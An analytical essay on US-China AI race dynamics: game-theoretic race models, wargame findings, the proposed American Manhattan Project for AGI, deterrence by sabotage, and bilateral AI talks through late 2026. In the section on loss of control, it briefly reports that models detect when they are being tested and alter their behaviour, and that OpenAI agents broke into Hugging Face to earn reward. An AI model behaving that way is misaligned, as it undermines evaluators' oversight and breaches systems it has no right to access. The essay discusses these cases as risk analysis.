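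In this model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. In one example, a follower at level 1 that deploys the basic version runs an 11 percent risk of disaster. At level 2, it can build an equally powerful system with a 1 percent risk. A follower with high enmity and a fair chance of winning may deploy early rather than wait to catch up. The leader may then also take more risks, to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower waits, and the danger rises only when it catches up.

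Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both countries hold back the most powerful versions of their AI if each attempt to use one has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17 percent, they always deploy them. Research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further cuts would reduce the overall risk, because the countries would already be deploying these versions.

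A method that makes a dangerous system only slightly safer could persuade a cautious government to use it, which complicates proposals for rivals to share AI safety methods. But where enmity is high and both countries would use the system regardless, sharing the method is more likely to reduce the risk. The result also concerns the safest equilibrium available to the two countries, which they might not reach.

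In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different exchange, in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the reward for being first is high, this exchange prevents a race only if the gap between leader and follower is moderate.

### Choosing more than once

The prisoner's dilemma model of Abraham and colleagues has no leader or follower, but its outcome depends heavily on countries choosing only once. In the earlier example, countries abandoned restraint because accelerating alone was worth 7 to a country, while mutual caution was worth only 6.

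Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. They assume that each country can see what the other did in the last round and will respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently. They also assume that speed doesn't affect what the countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. A country that breaks the agreement then gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, both countries accelerate from then on, and each has an expected payoff of 5. Restraint is worth 6, so both countries have reason to keep to it as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 50%.

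A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up. If AGI had a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, the threat would work as long as each country could detect a speed-up within 13 months. At 20 percent a month, each would have to detect it within three months.

This is probably too hopeful, because the model assumes that accelerating changes who gets AGI first but not how soon it arrives. If acceleration also brought AGI nearer, each country would have less time to notice. A country would also be harder to restrain if accelerating earned it more from its AI in the meantime. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could also give countries reason to cooperate.

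### When a moratorium is in a country's interest

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues published a model about superintelligence in which a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. Each of two states either pauses, with a safety of 1, or races, with a safety of 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe. *W* is the winner's advantage and plays the same role as enmity.

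Let *Q* be the probability that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. Let *σ* measure uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* measure how much racing improves a state's odds. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*Q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*Q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

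The follower has the higher thresholds because its rival is more likely to win. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, each state pauses if it thinks a catastrophe would cost at least this much:

| Lead | Leader, if the follower pauses | Follower, if the leader pauses | Leader, if the follower races | Follower, if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
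| 0.3 | Always pauses | 3.9 | Always pauses | 17.8 |

Suppose both states think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win is good, so *C* = 3. If they are level, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in a stag hunt. If the lead is 0.3, the leader pauses and the follower races, because racing is its only real chance of winning. The follower then wins 18 percent of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is about 3 percent. With a narrow lead, the result can be complete safety or a mutual race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

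If *C* is only 1.5, two states that are level both race. A lead of 0.3 would again cut the risk from 15 percent to about 3 percent, so the narrow lead is clearly worse in this case.

A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier. Cutting the prize *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a mutual pause between equals from 1.6 to 0.8. So does doubling *σ*, because racing is less attractive when it is harder to predict whether it will work. The threshold also depends on the assumption that racing carries a 15 percent risk. If the risk were 5 percent and racing gained correspondingly less speed, the threshold would be 2.9.

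Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. These show growing concern, but not that any government puts *C* above the threshold. A state that "pauses" can still win, so their pause resembles slow, fully safe development more than a ban.

### Role-playing the race

These models all leave out espionage, elections and attacks on the leader's data centres, which players can try in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about AI races. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

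Most games had 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions per turn and decides what AI research to do, and it can keep either secret. The facilitator decides the results, often with dice. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

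Gruetzemacher and colleagues identify twelve recurring patterns in the games. Teams spied on one another constantly and often stole AI models or research secrets. Companies usually sided with their own country. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, which casts doubt on the assumption of a single winner. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and they commonly broke the agreements they made. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

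The last finding is striking because many players knew about the dangers. But they were playing a game with victory conditions, and a disaster had no consequences for them. When there was an agreement, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it wanted to break it, which may have given players the idea. The facilitators had also designed the game and deliberately made AI progress fast.

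The study also rests largely on the recollections of facilitators, who filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so the games are poor evidence about how Chinese leaders would behave. The games can't show how likely an attack or a broken promise is, but they are more useful for revealing possibilities that the models leave out, above all that a country that is losing may turn to force.

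### Whether a narrowing lead is more dangerous

The models give different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about what a follower can do:

| Model | Effect of a narrowing lead | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More dangerous if both sides can see it | A follower that cuts enough corners is certain to win |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | More dangerous, especially in a decisive race | Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding |
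| Stafford and colleagues | Safer if enmity is high and the follower is capable, otherwise usually more dangerous | A follower can deploy before it catches up, and catching up makes it safer |
| Roussel and colleagues | More dangerous if catastrophe seems cheap, but easier to agree a pause if it seems costly | Each state can only race or pause completely |

The countries in the table choose only once, except in the model of Stafford and colleagues. So a leader whose rival is catching up cannot offer to slow down on the condition that the rival does too, which is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Repeated choices might make a close race easier to restrain, provided each country can see what the other is doing.

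All four models also end the race when one country wins. This makes a long lead look safer than it may be. A follower a year behind could still build its own AGI a year later, with whatever precautions it chose, unless the winner was able and willing to stop it.

A narrowing lead between the United States and China probably increases the danger, since both can see it and neither can count on the other's restraint. How much depends on how long safety work takes. In the 2013 model, if enmity is 0.6 and dropping all precautions would save ten months, the leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.5 when its lead shrinks from seven months to three. If dropping them would save only three months, a three-month lead is still enough for complete safety. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time dropping all precautions would save for frontier AI.

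Trying to lengthen the lead can also make the race more dangerous if it antagonizes the rival. If export controls raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.44.

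## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which listed this proposal first among the ten recommendations they considered most important. Whether such a programme would make Americans safer depends largely on how China would respond.

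### What the commission asked for

The commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

The project could have worked through contracts with industry rather than a secret government laboratory. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the original Manhattan Project had also used such contracts. The commissioners named no budget or safety requirements. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

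The proposal also left unclear what would count as success. The commissioners defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but in the same sentence also defined it as AI that would surpass the best humans at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that these are different standards.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's supporting chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), mostly describes an American lead. The United States was ahead in advanced chips, total compute, cloud services and models. Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind, although some analysts thought two Chinese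 models had matched GPT-4 by June.

The commissioners had good evidence that China wanted to lead the world in AI and use it in war, but a country can want both without trying to build AGI. Lovely found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends racing to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Kuiken's own argument did not depend on this, because he thought Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. The CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, which supports him. But a government that assumes the worst about a rival can also build weapons to match a lead that does not exist, as the United States did during the missile gap.

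### What the government has done since

In February 2025 the commissioners were still promoting the idea to lawmakers, who were busy with the budget. DeepSeek had released R1 two weeks earlier, and the commission's vice-chair, Randall Schriver, thought the timing was helpful because the Trump administration was considering tighter export controls.

The administration adopted the language of a race but set a different goal. In its July 2025 AI plan, it promised to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction and have government agencies, above all the Defense Department, buy more AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

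These goals lead to opposite policies on chips. Selling Nvidia's H200 to China helps a rival if the aim is to reach AGI first, but it can count as a success if the aim is for the world to use American technology. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing, even though Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

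In November 2025 Trump compared an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. The programme's purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI and government data, not to build AGI.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and feared that the Chinese government would use it to watch and manipulate everyone and so make its rule permanent. The essay therefore called for a trillion-dollar build-out of chips, data centres and power. Soon after, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that profits from such a build-out, which is a reason for caution about the argument but doesn't refute it.

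Later that year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a version in which a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. The group would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined, and confront those that refused with a superior military.

Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Unlike a country that is only just ahead, a country with a year's lead can stop for six months to make its AI safe and still finish first, and it could negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

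Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but describe another argument for it. Researchers may need very capable AI to learn how to control it, because they would study it and use it to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would also delay safety research, and the extra time would be less useful than it seems.

The argument about a healthy lead is a good one if racing really lengthens the lead. Suppose the United States is 48 months from AGI and China is 54, and either country could double its speed by racing:

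| | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 48 months | 54 months | 6 months |
| Only the United States races | 24 months | 54 months | 30 months |
| Both race | 24 months | 27 months | 3 months |

If making AGI safe takes five months at the end, the United States has enough time in the first two cases but not in the third, because racing has made its lead too short. Aschenbrenner's side could reply that AI would do much of the safety work too. If this cut the five months to two and a half, a three-month lead would be just enough.

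The leader would also have to be willing to use the time its lead gave it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do this, because it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would neither attack while the United States was getting ahead nor resist once the United States had won.

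Even a one-year lead might not give the United States a lasting advantage. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, asked what the United States would do during that year. A successful American AGI would show China that AGI was possible and urgent. If the United States were unwilling to attack the Chinese projects, it would have a year of faster growth and then face a rival with its own AGI.

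### How a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify the race also imply that it is dangerous. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, the others have good reason to attack before it is finished. An AI that could defeat a nuclear power might also be beyond its makers' control. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy. An advocate of racing could avoid these conclusions by expecting less from superintelligence, but would then have less reason to race.

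Rendall and colleagues name three dangers, and the simplest is that the United States might lose. At most one country can come first, and an American programme could lead China to put far more effort into a race it had not been trying to win.

The second danger they identify is war. A government that feared a sudden attack might let AI help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation. A country could also be confident of winning a war without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks. Because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, a race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which could already lead to war.

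Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a country would start a war just to stop a rival's AI project. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. But that disbelief would also make the leaders less careful about the third danger Rendall and colleagues identify, that nobody controls the winning AI.

This danger comes partly from how companies train AI. They reward a model for what it does, but they can't easily tell why it does it, so a model that behaves well in training may behave differently later. Current models often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Rendall and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as evidence that AI will knowingly break rules to earn a reward. This suggests that developers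 would need time to prevent superintelligence from escaping control, though it doesn't prove that it would escape.

A race would leave safety researchers less time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer who feels unable to stop.

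They also argue that making AI obey its users would not remove every danger. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, and governments could still go to war over AI. People might also hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lost control of their institutions. Legislation and treaties could reduce these dangers, but AI can't speed up lawmaking as easily as programming.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma to reflect all this. A mutual race is more dangerous than its advocates assume, and a country that races alone may not gain a decisive advantage:

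| Country 1's payoff | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country 1 races** | 3 (previously 4) | 1 (previously 2) |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This conclusion is weaker than it seems, because with these payoffs racing is never worse for Country 1 than holding back, and is better if there is any chance that Country 2 will race.

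Their case is stronger if one country's choice affects the other's, a possibility the table leaves out. For example, China might hold back with a probability of 70 percent if the United States did, but only 20 percent if the United States raced. If the payoffs are exact amounts, holding back is then worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to the United States, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If American racing cut the probability only to 60 percent, racing would be worth 2.2, slightly more than holding back. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much China's choice depends on America's.

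The result would also reverse if a mutual race were worse than falling under a rival's power, with a payoff of, say, −1 instead of 1. Country 1 would then never do better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a mutual race might be worse, because human extinction would be worse than Chinese or American dominance, but they leave the question open.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered an alternative to a Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, because letting the rival succeed would be worse. If every state knows this, none has much to gain by trying. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. The threats range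 from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, with military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

On this view, a public American project to win the race would provoke sabotage that would defeat it. Wang's part in the paper is surprising, because earlier that year he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told Trump that America must win the AI war.

Deterrence could prevent a race even if rivals don't trust each other, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might allow time for safety work and negotiation. But a state has to detect a rival's bid for AGI before it can stop it, and that is harder than detecting a nuclear test.

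False alarms could therefore be common. Suppose analysts notice a real bid for dominance 90 percent of the time and wrongly report one in 5 percent of the years without one. If a rival makes such a bid in one year out of 50, about 73 percent of the alarms are false. These figures are invented, but any rare event is hard to detect without many false alarms, and a state could respond to a false alarm here with an attack.

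Sabotage might also fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wartime, and expect AI projects to become better protected. Damage to a data centre would not erase the methods its owners had learned, so deterrence would at best slow progress for a while.

If sabotage became too difficult, a state would have to rely on the threat of military strikes. Between the United States and China, such a threat is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. Both governments would also have to agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance, because a state can't be deterred from crossing a line it doesn't recognize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an open race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

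### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, examined the belief that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in what China's leaders say or in public evidence about how the country invests.

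As early as 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently confirm his finding, but it gives more detail about what Chinese officials have written.

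The State Council's 2017 AI plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry in 2030. Lovely found that this was only a little above a market research company's forecast. The more recent AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for using AI across the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's chief economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that many countries adopted and none could keep for itself.

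The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for AGI. The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to "artificial general intelligence". That April, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, testified to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a technology that improves many industries and services, and that their goal is not AGI.

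Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. But they have had much less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

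Transformer also argues that a serious state effort would have to concentrate computing power, which the Chinese government has not done. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a national network to pool the capacity of many data centres, but the network is meant to give more users access to computing power, not to reserve it for one enormous training run. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion in the data-centre programme behind the network.

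Public documents can't rule out a secret Chinese programme, but it would be hard to equip because China is short of chips. A project with computing power equal to 200,000 H100s would have needed about 12 percent of the roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents that China probably had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and companies waiting for chips would probably have noticed.

The evidence therefore favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese government's intentions. But a Chinese company could still reach AGI first without any national plan, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. The government could also change its mind quickly if it saw an American project about to succeed, so Helberg's claim, which lacked evidence in 2024, could become true.

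### How belief in a race can create one

An American race programme is one of the things most likely to change the Chinese government's mind about holding back. In the version of the stag hunt in which being left behind is very harmful, a country holds back only if it is more than 72 percent sure that its rival will too. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is an 80 percent chance that the United States will hold back, so they do the same. The United States then announces a Manhattan Project for AGI, their estimate drops to 50 percent, and they start their own programme. American officials see that programme and wrongly conclude that China was racing all along.

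Neither government has to lie or want a race for this to happen. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a contributed article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, likens the rivalry to a security dilemma. It blames both countries' actions for the cycle, though its complaint about American restrictions also serves the Chinese government's interests.

The commission's proposal alone probably did not start this process. In the first reaction in China Daily (2024), experts said that the report made Washington look weak. The export controls have given Chinese leaders stronger evidence of American intentions, and a reason to support Huawei whether or not they cared about AGI.

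Talk of a race has had clearer effects within the United States. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that experts who had worried about the misuse of AI in general began to focus on China in 2021 and 2022. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. When the government asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for measures ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

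Some people who make these arguments surely believe them, and an argument can be right even if its proponents profit from it. But Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that giving up safety rules to win a race fails even as a security policy, because the lead soon disappears while the dangers from unsafe AI remain. As evidence that leads are short, Abiri cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Such percentages mean little, but a lag of three to eight months supports the same conclusion.

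Talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who want to slow down. The American researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its plan, which begins by describing a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

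## Talks on AI between the United States and China

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since May 2024. Both governments have published two points of agreement. The first is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second is that the two countries should hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither point limits how fast either country develops AI. Most of the meetings took place within weeks of new tariffs or export controls.

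### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry for the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement. In their separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. On the same day, Biden announced that he would raise the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25 to 100 percent and the tariff on Chinese chips from 25 to 50 percent.

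Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' accounts, they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022, so the commitment was new only for China. The agreement covered only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack or advise commanders, and it included no way to verify compliance. On 2 December the United States restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use.

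### The lull of 2025

The Geneva talks had no second round. In the spring of 2025 the two countries raised their tariffs on each other above 100 percent. In July, three days after the Trump administration published its AI plan, China proposed the international organisation that became WAICO. Chinese and Western scientists still met privately in Shanghai that month and called for safeguards to keep advanced AI under human control.

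When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, they suspended their newest export restrictions but announced nothing about AI safety. In the Chinese account, Xi named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that the White House promoted deals, while China promoted a doctrine. The June exchange of blacklistings and export restrictions began within three weeks of the announcement.

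The talks had also passed from the diplomats and technology officials who met in Geneva to trade negotiators. Fudan University explained in May that the trade teams already had a stable channel and used it often. It expected the talks to focus more on trade matters such as export controls.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said this round of trade talks included the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

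Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

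The White House fact sheet describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. According to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*).

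Neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also did not say who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick warning might prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials believed it.

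The rivalry continued during the visit. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent complained that China was behind on a promise to buy $17 billion of farm goods, and the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026)).

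### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The American trade representative had just pressed China to keep its promises on rare earths and farm purchases, while China had objected to American trade restrictions, according to *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented AI chips.

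Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the wording as "minimum guardrails", while Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives it as "joint guardrails" and notes that Trump provided no details.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi believes the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The article does not mention guardrails.

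Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this either, and Voice of America found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how such an agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

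Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would seem to forbid a drone that picks its own target in the last seconds of flight, while the second would probably allow it. If the leaders agreed only in conversation, they may have understood the agreement differently.

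On the day of the meeting, Trump also warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this warning with Xi's call for human control. Trump's positions are compatible if the guardrails are a private understanding between the two governments, but they would be hard to reconcile if those guardrails required rules for companies.

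Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the round of the AI dialogue due that month, and it is unclear whether they held one separately. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why rivals cooperate on some matters and compete on others

In the CNBC interview, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict with the rule about military decisions, which he thought had nothing to do with competition.

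An accidental war would hurt both countries, so a warning that prevents one helps both, whoever has the better models. But if both governments care mainly about who is ahead, a shipment of advanced chips to China is a gain for China and an equal loss for the United States, which leaves them nothing to agree on. The two governments can therefore be sincere about a channel for incident warnings and about export controls at the same time.

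Most matters are a mixture, though, including the one Bessent chose. Waiting for a human takes time, and the side that waits could lose a battle between fast machines. The rule is a small disadvantage only while people can still keep up with the machines.

Governments may also begin with the easiest issues. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to make progress on than AI or chips, and that early results could build trust.

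### The value of future dealings

A country may keep a deal even when it would gain by cheating today, because it wants the deal's benefits to continue, as in Abraham and colleagues' race with many rounds. Game theorists call such situations repeated games.

Suppose two countries make a deal. In each round, a country gets *R* if both keep it. A country that breaks it gets *T* once, after which neither keeps it and each gets *P* in every later round. Let *δ* be the probability that the two countries' dealings continue for another round. Keeping the deal is then worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total, and breaking it is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is at least as good when

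*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The next table applies this to two deals, with invented payoffs. A country gains little by hiding an embarrassing accident, but it could gain a lot by secretly breaking a limit on its best AI models.

| | Both keep it (*R*) | Breaking it once (*T*) | After it fails (*P*) | Lowest *δ* at which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 33% |
| Limits on the best models | 3 | 8 | 2 | 83% |

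If a round lasts a year and *δ* is 50 percent, keeping either deal is worth 6. Breaking the deal on alerts is worth 5.5, but breaking the deal on limits is worth 10. The two governments would therefore warn each other of accidents but still race to build better models.

More frequent dealings help the limits hold. Bessent said that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If a round lasts three months instead of a year, a 50 percent chance of surviving the year becomes an 84 percent chance of surviving each round, which is just enough for the limits to hold. All three payoffs shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same.

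The countries could also tie the two deals together, so that breaking either ends both. Breaking both at once would bring a country 11.5, compared with 6 for keeping both and 4 after they fail, so the threshold for the package would be 73 percent. That is easier to reach than 83 percent, but a dispute over the limits would also end the alerts. By keeping chip controls out of the September talks, the two governments gave up some bargaining power but made the incident channel safer.

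The argument fails if a government thinks breaking the deal will give it a decisive strategic advantage, because it then doesn't expect its rival to be able to punish it later.

A known end date causes a similar problem. In the last round, neither side has any future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. Both can foresee this, so the threat of ending the deal no longer deters cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029. Their successors might keep a deal going. Biden agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons nine weeks before leaving office, which makes sense if neither country had much to gain by breaking it.

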